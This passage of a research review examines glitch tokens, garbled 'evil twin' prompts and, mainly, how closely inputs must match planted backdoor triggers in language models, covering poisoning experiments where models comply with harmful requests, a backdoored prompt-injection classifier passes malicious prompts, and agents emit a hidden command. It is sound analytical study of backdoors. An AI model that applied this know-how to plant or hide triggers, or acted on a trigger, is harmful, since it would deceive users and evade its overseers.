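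One result from Li and colleagues casts doubt on the definition of a glitch token. They counted how often each model's glitch tokens occur in three datasets of instructions and conversations, and found that these tokens made up more than 2% of the text on average. Tokens that rarely appeared in training should not be that common in ordinary text. Their examples include "wurden", a frequent German word that one model repeated as "werden", and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't". Failing to spell or repeat these tokens is a real error, but it is unlikely to be caused by too little training on them. Counts based on the three tasks therefore mix under-trained tokens with well-trained ones that the model processes poorly.

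### Same tokeniser, different glitches

If under-training causes glitches, two models with the same tokeniser should differ when their training data differ. Land and Bartolo's counts include two such comparisons. Each row of the table gives the number of confirmed tokens among the roughly 1,000 candidates they tested.

| Tokeniser | Model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
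| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from The Pile, which they also used to train the model, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused the tokeniser but trained on other data, and about 18 times as many tokens failed. I find this the best evidence for the mismatch explanation, although the models also differ in size and training procedure.

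Larger models seem to have fewer confirmed tokens. Gemma 2B had 3,161 and Gemma 7B had 800, with the same vocabulary. Llama 2 is an exception, with 20 in the 7B model and 32 in the 70B model. If two models in a family saw much the same text, a difference between them must come partly from how well each learns from a few occurrences, or how well it copies a token it has barely learned.

Different models share only some of their glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 1,827, which they put at 65% similarity. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 shared 1,070, or 34%. Llama 2 13B and Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned Llama model of the same size, shared 955, or 42%. A list from one model is therefore a good source of candidates for another with the same tokeniser, but each candidate still needs testing.

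### Current models and repair by re-encoding

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks (repetition, spelling and counting) on every token of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. The failure rate ranged from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for an older Mistral model. On the repetition task alone, the rates were 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 9.6% for the Mistral model.

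These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the problem has grown tenfold since 2024. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues found 11,733 that failed repetition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Tang and colleagues require an exact copy in a single greedy reply, so they count a fragment as a glitch if the model completes it to a whole word. Land and Bartolo count a token only if its probability stays below 1% across several prompts that strongly invite it. The evidence for closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues list GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but they cite forum posts, and the one on GPT-6 is a bug report about endless repetition, which could have other causes.

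Their repair method, GlitchPatch, replaces a glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the model and the text unchanged. The simple repair described earlier, which deletes the token's last merge from the tokeniser, also broke 6–10% of the normal tokens in the two models they tried, because longer words depended on that merge. GlitchPatch instead applies a replacement only where the glitch token itself appears.

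To find the replacement, the algorithm lists ways to spell the string with normal tokens and shortlists up to eight. It compares each of these with the original on 12 prompts that involve repeating, spelling or measuring the string. With the default settings, the score is

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

N_fix is the number of failures the new sequence corrects, N_reg the number of earlier successes it spoils, m₊ the number of earlier successes, and Δ the number of extra tokens. Suppose a model passes 6 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A new sequence that corrects 5 failures, spoils 1 success and adds 2 tokens scores 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.079. This exceeds the minimum of 0.05, but a second spoiled success would make the score negative. The winning sequence must also pass seven further prompts before it enters a lookup table.

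This repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average and cut the mean failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. Splitting every glitch token at its last merge, again only where it appears, repaired 38–44% of them in three of the models. So the choice of pieces matters a good deal, even though every choice spells the same string. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, 5% of the glitch tokens were short units or single bytes that no other tokens could spell.

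The 85.1% probably overstates how well GlitchPatch works, because the method selects each sequence for success at the same three skills that the final test measures, though the test uses different wording. Tang and colleagues also tried 2,000 glitch tokens per model in more practical tasks: answering questions about a named thing, copying text and completing identifiers in code. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy across five models from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong.

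Another of their measurements is more informative about the fallback prediction. They placed glitch tokens in ordinary passages and measured how well each model predicted the 32 tokens that followed. Re-encoding the glitch token reduced the loss on those 32 tokens by only 3.8% on average. If re-encoding removes most of the disturbance, the disturbance was small, and most glitch tokens, in this broad sense, may do little harm to the model's predictions of the text that follows. The bizarre replies come from prompts about the token itself, which give the model no other information to use.

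### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

Re-encoding works because models tolerate unfamiliar token sequences, as Zheng and colleagues showed by splitting ordinary text at random. When the text was split into single characters, the three instruction-tuned models they tested kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% of their usual benchmark performance. Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. This gradual decline suggests that the models assemble words from their pieces and make more errors when there are more pieces.

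The unfamiliar encoding sometimes improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally receives a long number in groups of three digits counted from the left, so 1000000 is split into 100, 000 and 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000 and 000, which matches place value. That change alone raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into characters raised its accuracy at choosing the right description of a program from 68.6% to 82.9%. The model had presumably seen few or no inputs in these forms during training, so it must have applied what it had learned about the individual tokens from other text.

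The pretrained-only models gave misspelt replies, but at least one had evidently extracted the meaning of the request. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, it replied that it was glad to hear about the guests. Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model process the odd encoding as misspelt text, and that a pretrained model continues in the same style because its task is to continue whatever it is given.

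To find out what removes this habit, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions and responses, varying one feature of the training at a time. The important feature was putting the instruction and the response in separate turns. A model trained this way can treat the request as badly spelt and still reply in clean prose. This agrees with the "blind guess" experiments on unfamiliar questions, where fine-tuning also determined the default response.

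A model that can recover a familiar word from an encoding it never saw may also recover a backdoor trigger the same way. Zheng and colleagues did not test backdoored models, so this is only a reason to expect that some backdoors will respond to inexact versions of their triggers.

### Prompts that only a model can use

The re-encoded texts still spell something readable. Researchers have also found strings that look like nonsense to people and yet produce specific, useful output. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) starts from a normal prompt and searches for a different string that gives the model the same distribution over replies. The search minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

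KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

P and Q are the probabilities of each reply y under the two prompts, and the divergence is zero only if P and Q are equal for every reply. Suppose there are two possible replies and the normal prompt gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, a string that gives 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that gives 10% and 90% has about 1.76.

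Many of the strings with low divergence were garbled, and the paper calls them evil twins. In its examples, they came closer to the original prompt's effect than readable reconstructions written by GPT-4. They also transferred to various other open and proprietary models. *RLPrompt* had found something similar in 2022 with older and much smaller models. It used reinforcement learning to assemble prompts for tasks such as changing the sentiment of a sentence, and one of its prompts was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Its prompts all transferred between models to some extent. Those learned on small models did as well or better on larger ones, but those learned on large models lost much of their effect on smaller ones.

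Transfer suggests that different models learn some of the same associations between tokens and behaviour, perhaps because they train on overlapping web text. It would be hard to explain if the response to a strange string depended only on accidents in one network's weights. A garbled prompt may contain enough words with the right associations, in which case the model is responding to those familiar parts and the rest has no effect.

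If models responded only to the familiar parts of a prompt, shuffling its words should do little damage. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reviews earlier work and describes mixed evidence. One experiment found machine-generated prompts more fragile under reordering than natural ones. Another found them more, less or equally fragile, depending on the model family. The prompts that transferred best contained more English words and depended less on their order, which fits the idea. But an analysis of activations found that machine-generated prompts often follow different paths through a model's layers from comparable natural text. So similar output doesn't prove that the model processed two prompts in the same way, and its response to one exact string is weak evidence of how it will respond to an altered version.

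These prompts also come from a search algorithm that tried many candidates and kept those that produced the desired output. They show that strings with structured effects exist, but not that they are common. A nonsense string chosen at random might well produce a request for clarification.

### Unknown exposure

Training can explain why glitch tokens and garbled prompts have different effects. A garbled prompt consists mostly of tokens with well-trained embeddings, which activate features the model uses constantly. A token untouched by training contributes an arbitrary vector, and the model's reply to a question about it can be arbitrary too. For the three predictions, this means novelty alone does not produce erratic output. A new sequence can still activate a broad feature, and fallback seems most likely when the rest of the prompt provides enough usable context.

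But nobody controlled the training data in these experiments, and outside OLMo few researchers could count how often a token occurred in it. One or two documents can matter. The developers of StarCoder2, an open code model, published the data used to train its tokeniser, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single file that repeated one piece of filler text. Such a token might then occur never, once or a hundred times in the model's own training data, depending on filtering that outsiders usually cannot see.

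ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan", one of the original glitch tokens and a username from Reddit's counting forum, as "182". A LessWrong reader suggested that such usernames had appeared alongside numbers in the training data. If so, the model had learned the association from a few comments left after filtering. If the filter had removed every comment, the number was a coincidence. To distinguish a weak memory from an arbitrary output, researchers need to know exactly which documents contained the string, and the simplest way to know is to plant the string themselves.

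## Experiments with altered versions of a planted trigger

To test how closely an input must match a planted trigger, researchers change the trigger and count how often the target behaviour still appears. They have removed, reversed or separated its words, replaced them with synonyms, or moved the whole phrase. One model responded to a single punctuation mark from its trigger, while another behaved normally on more than 90% of inputs that nearly matched its trigger.

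### Words that work only as a phrase

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) worked mostly with FLAN-T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to label short film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive training reviews (5% of that class) and left the labels unchanged. They then added the phrase to negative test reviews and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share that the model labeled positive. The ASR was 99.23% with the whole phrase and 20.94% with "seriously" alone.

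A model fine-tuned without poison mislabelled 9.87% of negative reviews that ended with the whole phrase, so part of that 20.94% is ordinary error. Compared with this baseline, the single word raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points and the whole phrase raised it by about 89. Raghuram and colleagues contrast this with convolutional image classifiers, in which part of a visual trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

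When "seriously" was the whole trigger in a separate model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.86%. The word had little effect in the first model because it had always appeared in training as part of a phrase.

Synonyms worked better than fragments, with one exception. "Tell me earnestly" had an attack success rate of 97.48% and "tell me sincerely" 90.68%, but "tell me solemnly" had only 16.34%. (The paper's text lists "solemnly" among the successful substitutes, but its results contradict this.) The low rate for "tell me solemnly" shows that "tell me" isn't enough by itself, and neither is "seriously".

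These figures don't fit the simple logistic model described earlier, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the target behaviour. Starting from the unpoisoned 9.87%, "seriously" adds 0.88 and "tell me solemnly" adds 0.58. If the effects were additive, the whole phrase would succeed on about 32% of reviews instead of 99%. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over many reviews as a single review, and "solemnly" may itself make a review sound more negative. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the model learned a feature that needs "tell me" and a suitable adverb together.

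Raghuram and colleagues also removed words from a longer trigger, "Give your honest opinion". On short film reviews, "Give your honest" had an ASR of 90.68%, "honest opinion" 87.94% and "Give your opinion" 64.47%, so removing "honest" lowered the ASR more than removing "opinion". The same fragments had much lower ASRs on Amazon product reviews, at 56.41%, 39.00% and 21.95%, although the whole phrase worked almost every time on both. A trigger's precision on one type of text may therefore be a poor guide to its precision on another. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the ASR above 93% on all four sets of reviews they tried.

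The position of the phrase also mattered. A model trained with "tell me seriously" at the end of reviews had an ASR of 67.87% when the phrase came at the start and 35.20% when it came at a random point. A model trained with the phrase after the tenth word had an ASR of 84.87% when the phrase was in that position and 96.60% when it was at the end, so this backdoor was not tied to the position used in training. A phrase in the middle of a sentence may be harder to process, and Raghuram and colleagues suggest something similar. When they moved randomly placed phrases to the nearest sentence boundary during both training and testing, the ASR rose from 63.82% to 97.37%.

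### Word order and distance

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, ran similar tests on models with two to three billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ten text tasks with about 500 examples each. In 150 of those examples, they inserted the name "James Bond" and changed the label to the target label. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on classification tasks not in the training data.

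In Llama 3.2-3B, the full name "James Bond" had an attack success rate of 86.8%, compared with 42.7% for "James" alone and 40.8% for "Bond" alone. The poisoned model also gave the target label about 20% of the time after the unrelated name pair "Tom Jerry". Above that baseline, each half of the name had about a third of the full name's effect. Results for Qwen 2.5-3B were almost the same. In Gemma 2-2B, the single words reached 47–50%, compared with 98% for the full name.

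Reversing the words to "Bond James" lowered the ASR substantially. Replacing "James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind", also lowered it but left a clear effect. "Jim" is a form of the same name, whereas "Bind" resembles "Bond" mainly in spelling. Sivapiromrat and colleagues attribute the remaining effect in both cases to closeness in embedding space. If they are right, strings that no person would think of as related to the trigger may also set off a backdoor.

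They also put ordinary words between the two halves of the name. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a Llama 3.2-3B model trained on "James Bond" alone and for others trained on several name pairs.

| Words between "James" and "Bond" | Trained on one trigger | Trained on several very similar triggers | Trained on several less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
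| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

When 20 words separated the two words, the model trained on one trigger responded about as often as it did to "James" alone. The ASR was above about 67% when the words were adjacent and below that when they were far apart. If the words only added their separate effects to the log-odds, it would be about 67% at any distance and in either order. The model had therefore learned something about the pair as a unit, along with a weaker response to each word.

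The other two columns show that the poisoned examples can make a backdoor broader. The researchers added more name pairs, such as "Jim Bar", each with its own poisoned examples. When the embeddings of these pairs were very close to that of "James Bond", the distance between the words stopped mattering and the ASR for "James" alone rose to 70.9%. Less similar pairs had almost no such effect, and the ASR for "James" stayed at 43.0%. Both models were trained on extra triggers, so the extra poison alone does not explain the difference. Unlike a single trigger, several similar triggers give the model information about which changes should still activate the backdoor, because one feature common to all of them fits the poisoned examples.

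### Random subsets of a trigger

In these two papers, the experimenters chose which words to keep, but Bullwinkel and colleagues selected tokens at random. They fine-tuned models from three families to repeat one hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random selections of its tokens at each size from zero to N, added them to prompts the models had not seen, and counted how often the hostile sentence appeared.

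All three families responded to some incomplete triggers. A single token set off the behaviour about half the time in the 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini, with about four billion parameters, responded less.

The Gemma figure is an average over different tokens, so individual tokens may have worked more or less than half the time. The vertical bar was sufficient by itself. A simple rule could produce a similar average. For example, if a hypothetical trigger had four tokens, two of them bars, and only the bars worked, single tokens chosen at random would succeed 50% of the time.

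Other models responded to strings with a similar meaning, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the response depends on the model. They saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. But the comparison included only one model size from each family, so an effect of size would be hard to separate from differences between families. The families also use different tokenisers, so keeping three tokens may preserve more of the trigger in one model than in another.

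### One citation that stands for many

Lelle (2026), in the single-author preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a wider range of variants. The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The classifier labeled malicious prompts as harmless when they contained the trigger, a citation of one section of an RFC (a numbered technical document about the internet).

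Lelle expected the model to learn a general pattern such as "a technical authority followed by a section number". To check, he placed 42 different phrases before the malicious test prompts and calculated the ASR for each type of phrase. The table shows the ASR for most of these types, for adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Phrase before the prompt | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
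|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST references with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| The same references without a section number | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
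| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, almost any RFC citation set off the backdoor, and removing the section number made little difference. References to other standards and security documents seldom worked, even when they had the same form. These results did not match the expected pattern. Two of the four non-RFC references with section numbers also began with "per", the first word of the trigger, so their 17% activation rate may not reflect a general idea of technical authority.

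Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, because the backdoor seems to depend mainly on "RFC", which can be called its anchor. The trigger also worked every time when written entirely in capitals or in lower case, even though both changes alter the tokens the model receives. The learned feature must therefore cover several tokenisations of the same letters.

The unrelated rare phrases test whether the model had learned to produce the target behaviour in response to any odd string, an idea from the earlier experiments on unfamiliar questions. These phrases set off the behaviour only 3% of the time, so this model was not responding to strangeness alone. However, the trigger was an RFC citation, which is not very strange, and a trigger of made-up words might give a different result.

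Lelle also suggests that the model first learns something close to the exact string and only later shifts to the broader RFC feature. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations with a section number succeeded 49% as often as the exact trigger, and with 50 they succeeded 96% as often. The same pattern could appear without any shift, because the ASR can't exceed 100%. If the exact trigger always adds 1.2 more to the log-odds of success than another RFC citation does, the other citation succeeds about 25% of the time when the exact trigger succeeds 53% of the time, and about 97% when the exact trigger reaches 99%. The difference in the learned association is the same in both cases, but the difference in ASR almost disappears. These numbers are close to Lelle's, so the table alone does not show that the model shifted to the broader feature.

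### How a token becomes the anchor

When Lelle used the same RFC trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, the anchor was "per" instead of "RFC". Phrases that began with a lower-case "per" had a mean ASR of 90%, even when the rest was a random rare phrase, compared with 5% for other phrases. Lelle poisoned only three adapters, of which two had a strong backdoor and the third responded to its own trigger just 30% of the time.

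All the poisoned examples contained both "per" and "RFC", so the data did not determine which of them should matter. A small change to the logistic model shows how training could still favour one. Let each token i in the trigger produce an internal signal of strength aᵢ:

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢtᵢ

Gradient descent changes the weight wᵢ in proportion to aᵢ, and the model multiplies that weight by aᵢ again when it calculates z. A token's contribution to the log-odds therefore grows in proportion to aᵢ², so a token with three times the signal strength of another gains nine times as much influence.

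If three tokens have strengths 3, 1 and 1, with the same starting point of −6 and total rise of 8.50 as in the earlier example, the strong token receives 6.95 of the rise and each weak one 0.77. The target behaviour then appears 72% of the time with the strong token alone, but only about 1% of the time with the two weak tokens together. With equal weights, it appeared 4% of the time with one token and 42% with two. A moderate difference in signal strength is therefore enough to create an anchor.

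This difference tends to persist. Once the model can fit the poisoned examples using the strong token, the updates to every weight become small, so the weak tokens are unlikely to become as influential.

Clean examples weaken a word as an anchor when the word is common in the fine-tuning data. Lelle's clean dataset had only 546 prompts, and few of them may have started with "per". The word may therefore have been a reliable sign of poison in that position, even if it is common in English.

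Signal strength depends on a model's tokeniser and on what the model learned before fine-tuning. This could explain why Qwen and Llama developed different anchors after training on the same kind of poisoned examples. It is still a hypothesis because the phrase tests show which token matters but not why. A researcher could test it by measuring signal strengths before fine-tuning, predicting the anchor for several triggers, and checking the predictions after fine-tuning. Lelle's causal patching, which replaces activations inside the network, traces the Qwen backdoor mainly to the middle and later feed-forward layers, but that finding concerns where the response arises after training.

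Lelle trained Qwen on a different trigger, a phrase twice as long that was made from common English tokens and claimed an administrator's authority. The model learned a feature that required several of the tokens rather than a single anchor. Changing the verb or the ending did not stop the feature from activating, but changing the capitalization did. No other type of phrase in the set activated it, including other claims of authority, which resemble the trigger in meaning.

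This agrees with the earlier prediction that a rare combination of common words should make a more precise trigger than a rare word. But the evidence is limited to one trigger, which also differed from the RFC citation in length and subject. Its backdoor was also weaker, with a mean ASR of 79% over three training runs at 25 poisoned examples, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger. This may explain some of its apparent precision, because phrases that failed to activate it might have activated a stronger backdoor.

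### Where near-triggers usually fail

Souly and colleagues' results seem to contradict much of this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when three made-up, Latin-sounding words followed the request, and to refuse otherwise. They examined one model in detail, trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the exact trigger, refused 93% of those that had a similar but different trigger, and refused all of those that had no trigger.

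Near-trigger accuracy was also high in the other Llama fine-tuning runs. In the model where it was 93%, strings similar to the trigger led to compliance in 7% of cases, while prompts with neither the trigger nor a similar string never did, so the condition the model learned did not match the trigger exactly.

Their language-switching experiments with Pythia-6.9B gave less stable results. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat when training consisted only of poisoned batches, but clean accuracy did not. The design of the documents may explain why clean accuracy was unaffected. Each document stayed in English until the trigger appeared, so even a fully poisoned batch contained plenty of normal text without a trigger, but it contained no examples of strings similar to the trigger followed by normal English.

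Near-trigger accuracy then recovered quickly during training on clean text, while the ASR declined slowly. A general weakening of the association between trigger and output would produce this pattern, because the near-trigger had a weaker effect to begin with and would lose most of it first. For example, suppose the log-odds of the backdoor output are 5 with the exact trigger and −1.5 with a near-trigger, giving an ASR of 99% and near-trigger accuracy of 82%. If clean training lowers both log-odds by 2, the ASR falls only to 95%, but near-trigger accuracy rises to 97%. The model may instead have learned to tell the trigger from similar strings, though clean web text is unlikely to contain many strings similar to three made-up words.

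### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which near-triggers the experimenter chooses. For example, Lelle's adapter with 50 poisoned examples would have a near-trigger accuracy of 0% if tested only on the trigger with different capitals or spacing, 4% on other RFC citations with a section number, 83% on similar references to other standards, and 97% on unrelated rare phrases. Souly and colleagues describe their near-triggers as similar-looking but distinct strings, so their model could score 93% even if it responds to a broad feature that most of those strings lacked. A high score on one set of near-triggers is therefore weak evidence of exact matching. Raghuram and colleagues and Sivapiromrat and colleagues also kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test string, which makes the choice of near-triggers the best-tested explanation for the disagreement.

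Tests of which words make up the trigger have been more limited. Lelle compared the RFC citation with the common-word phrase on the same base model and task, and found that the two triggers led to different kinds of learned features. Raghuram and colleagues found that "honest" alone had an ASR of 51.53% on film reviews, while "seriously" had 20.94%, but those models were also fine-tuned on different data. Neither comparison separates the effect of the words' rarity from the effects of their number and meaning.

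Two studies give more direct evidence that the base model matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues taught the same trigger and target behaviour to three model families and found different levels of tolerance for changes to the trigger. Lelle found different anchors in Qwen and Llama. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found much more similar results across three models, so changing the base model does not always change the result by much. None of these comparisons shows which property is responsible, because the models differ in architecture, tokeniser and pretraining data at once.

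How common the target behaviour already is may also matter, because a weak push towards it is easier to see when the behaviour is fairly common. In the film-review experiment, the single word "seriously" added 0.88 to the log-odds, which raised the error rate from about 10% to 21%. If the target behaviour started at 0.25%, the same push would raise it only to about 0.6%, and near-trigger accuracy would still be over 99%. This could help explain why near-triggers rarely made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. It can't explain every result, since the hostile sentence in the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues hardly ever appears in ordinary replies, yet a single token could still produce it in Gemma.

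Contrasting examples in the training data are another plausible explanation, but there is much less direct evidence for it. Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned request in the Llama fine-tuning data with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. The model learns from these pairs to refuse when the trigger is absent, but they contain no direct information about strings that resemble it. In Pythia, near-trigger accuracy fell in the runs with fully poisoned batches but not when the researchers mixed clean text with the poisoned examples. The clean text may explain this difference, but the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, including the learning rate and the amount of poison in each batch.

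The experiment with several name pairs showed that more varied poisoned examples can broaden a backdoor when the triggers are closely related. It did not include examples that pair near misses of the trigger with normal responses, which should narrow the backdoor if the same reasoning holds. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that additional training of this kind could sharpen a trigger, but they did not test it.

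## Experiments with triggers defined by a category or a rule

In most of the previous experiments, the attacker used one fixed phrase, and the model responded to other strings only if they kept some of its words or meaning. For instance, references to other standards seldom activated Lelle's RFC backdoor. An attacker can also vary the trigger during training, so that the triggers share only a category. The tester then tries members of the category that were not in the training data. If one of them produces the target behaviour, the model can't have memorised the whole string, though it may have memorised part of it.

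### File paths that no poisoned document contained

The ordinary-string trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their command-line agents is a category of this kind, covering any file path that includes a particular company's name. They wrote 995 requests for help with setting up software and inserted such a path into each, using 982 paths that don't appear in the poisoned documents. They then repeated the test, changing only the paths, which they took from the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model produced the target command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of the prompts with new paths and 92.2% of the prompts with paths from the poisoned documents.

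The model responded to familiar and unfamiliar paths at practically the same rate. If it had stored a list of complete paths, it would have responded only to the familiar ones. The rates would also have differed if it had learned a general pattern but remembered some individual paths as well.

But pass@32 could hide a gap between the two sets of paths. If a prompt's chance of success per attempt fell from 20% to 10%, its chance of at least one success in 32 would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%. The smaller models are more informative because their scores were well below 100%. With new paths, the 1.7B model averaged 55.9% after fine-tuning and the 0.6B model 14.2%, and Hu and colleagues report nearly identical rates for the two sets of paths at every size. Success varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed (from 29.2% to 86.8% at 1.7B, and from 83.8% to 97.7%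 at 4B). This variation matters for predicting the strength of such a backdoor, but less for comparing the two sets of paths, because the same models were tested on both.

The simple logistic model from the theory section shows why variety should have this effect. Suppose N strings share one feature, each also has a feature of its own, and the poisoned examples use all the strings equally often. Every poisoned example raises the shared weight, but only one in N raises any particular string's own weight, so the shared weight grows N times as much as each string's own weight. If the log-odds for a string seen in training rise by 8.50, from −6 as before, the shared weight contributes 8.50·N/(N + 1) of that rise, and a new string from the same category gets only this shared part.

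| Different strings in the poison (N) | Target behaviour on a familiar string | On a new string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 84.9% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.8% |

The numbers are invented, and a real network's features will differ in strength. But when the poisoned data contains many paths, training puts little pressure on the model to learn any one of them, which fits the tiny gap that Hu and colleagues measured.

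The shared feature is harder to identify. Every new path contained the company's name, so a model that responded to the name alone would pass the test. The setup requests may also have contributed. When Hu and colleagues prepared prompts for their rare-string trigger, they removed requests to download, install or bootstrap software because these could act as a trigger by themselves. The prompts for the path trigger are roughly that kind of request. The poisoned models hardly ever produced the command on ordinary shell tasks or on trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, but neither set included a setup request with another company's path. Three more sets of prompts would narrow the feature down: the same requests with a different company's name in the path, with the original company's name outside a path, and with no path at all.

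### Words with a similar meaning

An older experiment tested words that the model had not seen used as triggers. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo write control programs for a small robot vehicle. They gave the model 12 worked examples in its prompt and did no training. In six of the examples, the instruction included "slowly", "gradually" or "carefully", and the program contained a hidden defect that took effect only when a particular picture was in the camera's view.

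With the picture in view, the attack succeeded in 100%, 95% and 90% of trials for the three words from the examples. It succeeded in 85% for "slower" and 75% for "tardily", neither of which was in the examples, and in 83% on average for shortened or misspelt forms of "slowly". The paper's vehicle tests generally used 20 trials each, so the difference between the two new words would be two trials.

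Neither word cleanly tests the natural explanation, similar meaning, because "slower" contains "slow" and "tardily" has the "-ly" ending of all three original words. A model that had learned to respond to any adverb describing how to drive would also respond to "tardily", but it would respond to "quickly" too, which Liu and colleagues did not report trying. The poisoned examples were also in the prompt, so the model could compare the new instruction directly with them, and the backdoor disappears when they are removed. Backdoors in the weights respond less uniformly to synonyms, as the film-review experiment showed.

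### The same trigger in another language

Translating a trigger can change nearly all of its tokens while keeping its meaning. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, on 5,000 instructions in each of 12 languages. In one experiment, they poisoned a fifth of the Spanish and Indonesian instructions by appending a short, friendly sentence to each request and replacing the response with a hostile one in English. They then tested translations of the sentence in the ten languages they had not poisoned.

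| Test language | Among the languages BLOOM's pretraining lacked, according to He and colleagues | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | No | 99.8% |
| French | No | 98.7% |
| Portuguese | No | 96.3% |
| English | No | 95.0% |
| Chinese | No | 92.3% |
| Russian | Yes | 46.8% |
| Japanese | Yes | 8.0% |
| Korean | Yes | 2.0% |
| Thai | Yes | 0.5% |
| German | Yes | 0.0% |

The French and Portuguese sentences may share word fragments with the Spanish one. The Chinese sentence shares no letters with either poisoned language, so its 92.3% is the best evidence in the table for a trigger that depends on meaning. The failures are also consistent with such a trigger, because the 5,000 clean German instructions in the fine-tuning data are too little to teach a model much about which German and Spanish sentences mean the same thing.

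One other explanation is still possible, which is that the model learned to respond to any comment added to the end of a request, since the trigger sentence was such a comment. He and colleagues checked the model's ordinary abilities with four multilingual benchmarks, which would not expose a rule of that sort, but testing a different Chinese comment in the same place would.

They also tested the trigger sentence in English, untranslated, in all 12 languages. The average ASR was above 95%, about 35 points higher than with translations. Since no language can exceed 100%, the five languages that barely appeared in BLOOM's training data must have averaged at least 88%, even though translated triggers had no effect in them.

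However, an identical trigger string does not always activate a backdoor when the surrounding text is in another language. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, trained three models to rate the toxicity of text and planted one short, rare trigger in a single language at a time. They tested the trigger inside text in that language and in five others. The paper's averages include tests in the poisoned language, which overstates the transfer between languages. Without those tests, the mean ASR is about 66% for Gemma 7B, 11% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Aya Expanse 8B.

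In Aya, the backdoor succeeded on 51% to 94% of inputs in the poisoned language and almost never in other languages. In Gemma, transfer between languages depended on which language was poisoned. A trigger planted in English text succeeded on 92.6% of Hindi inputs, while one planted in Hindi text succeeded on 86.6% of Hindi inputs and at most 1.8% of inputs in any other language. The Hindi-poisoned model had evidently learned a condition something like "this string, in Hindi text". Its poisoned examples fit that condition as well as they fit the string alone, because the string always appeared in Hindi text.

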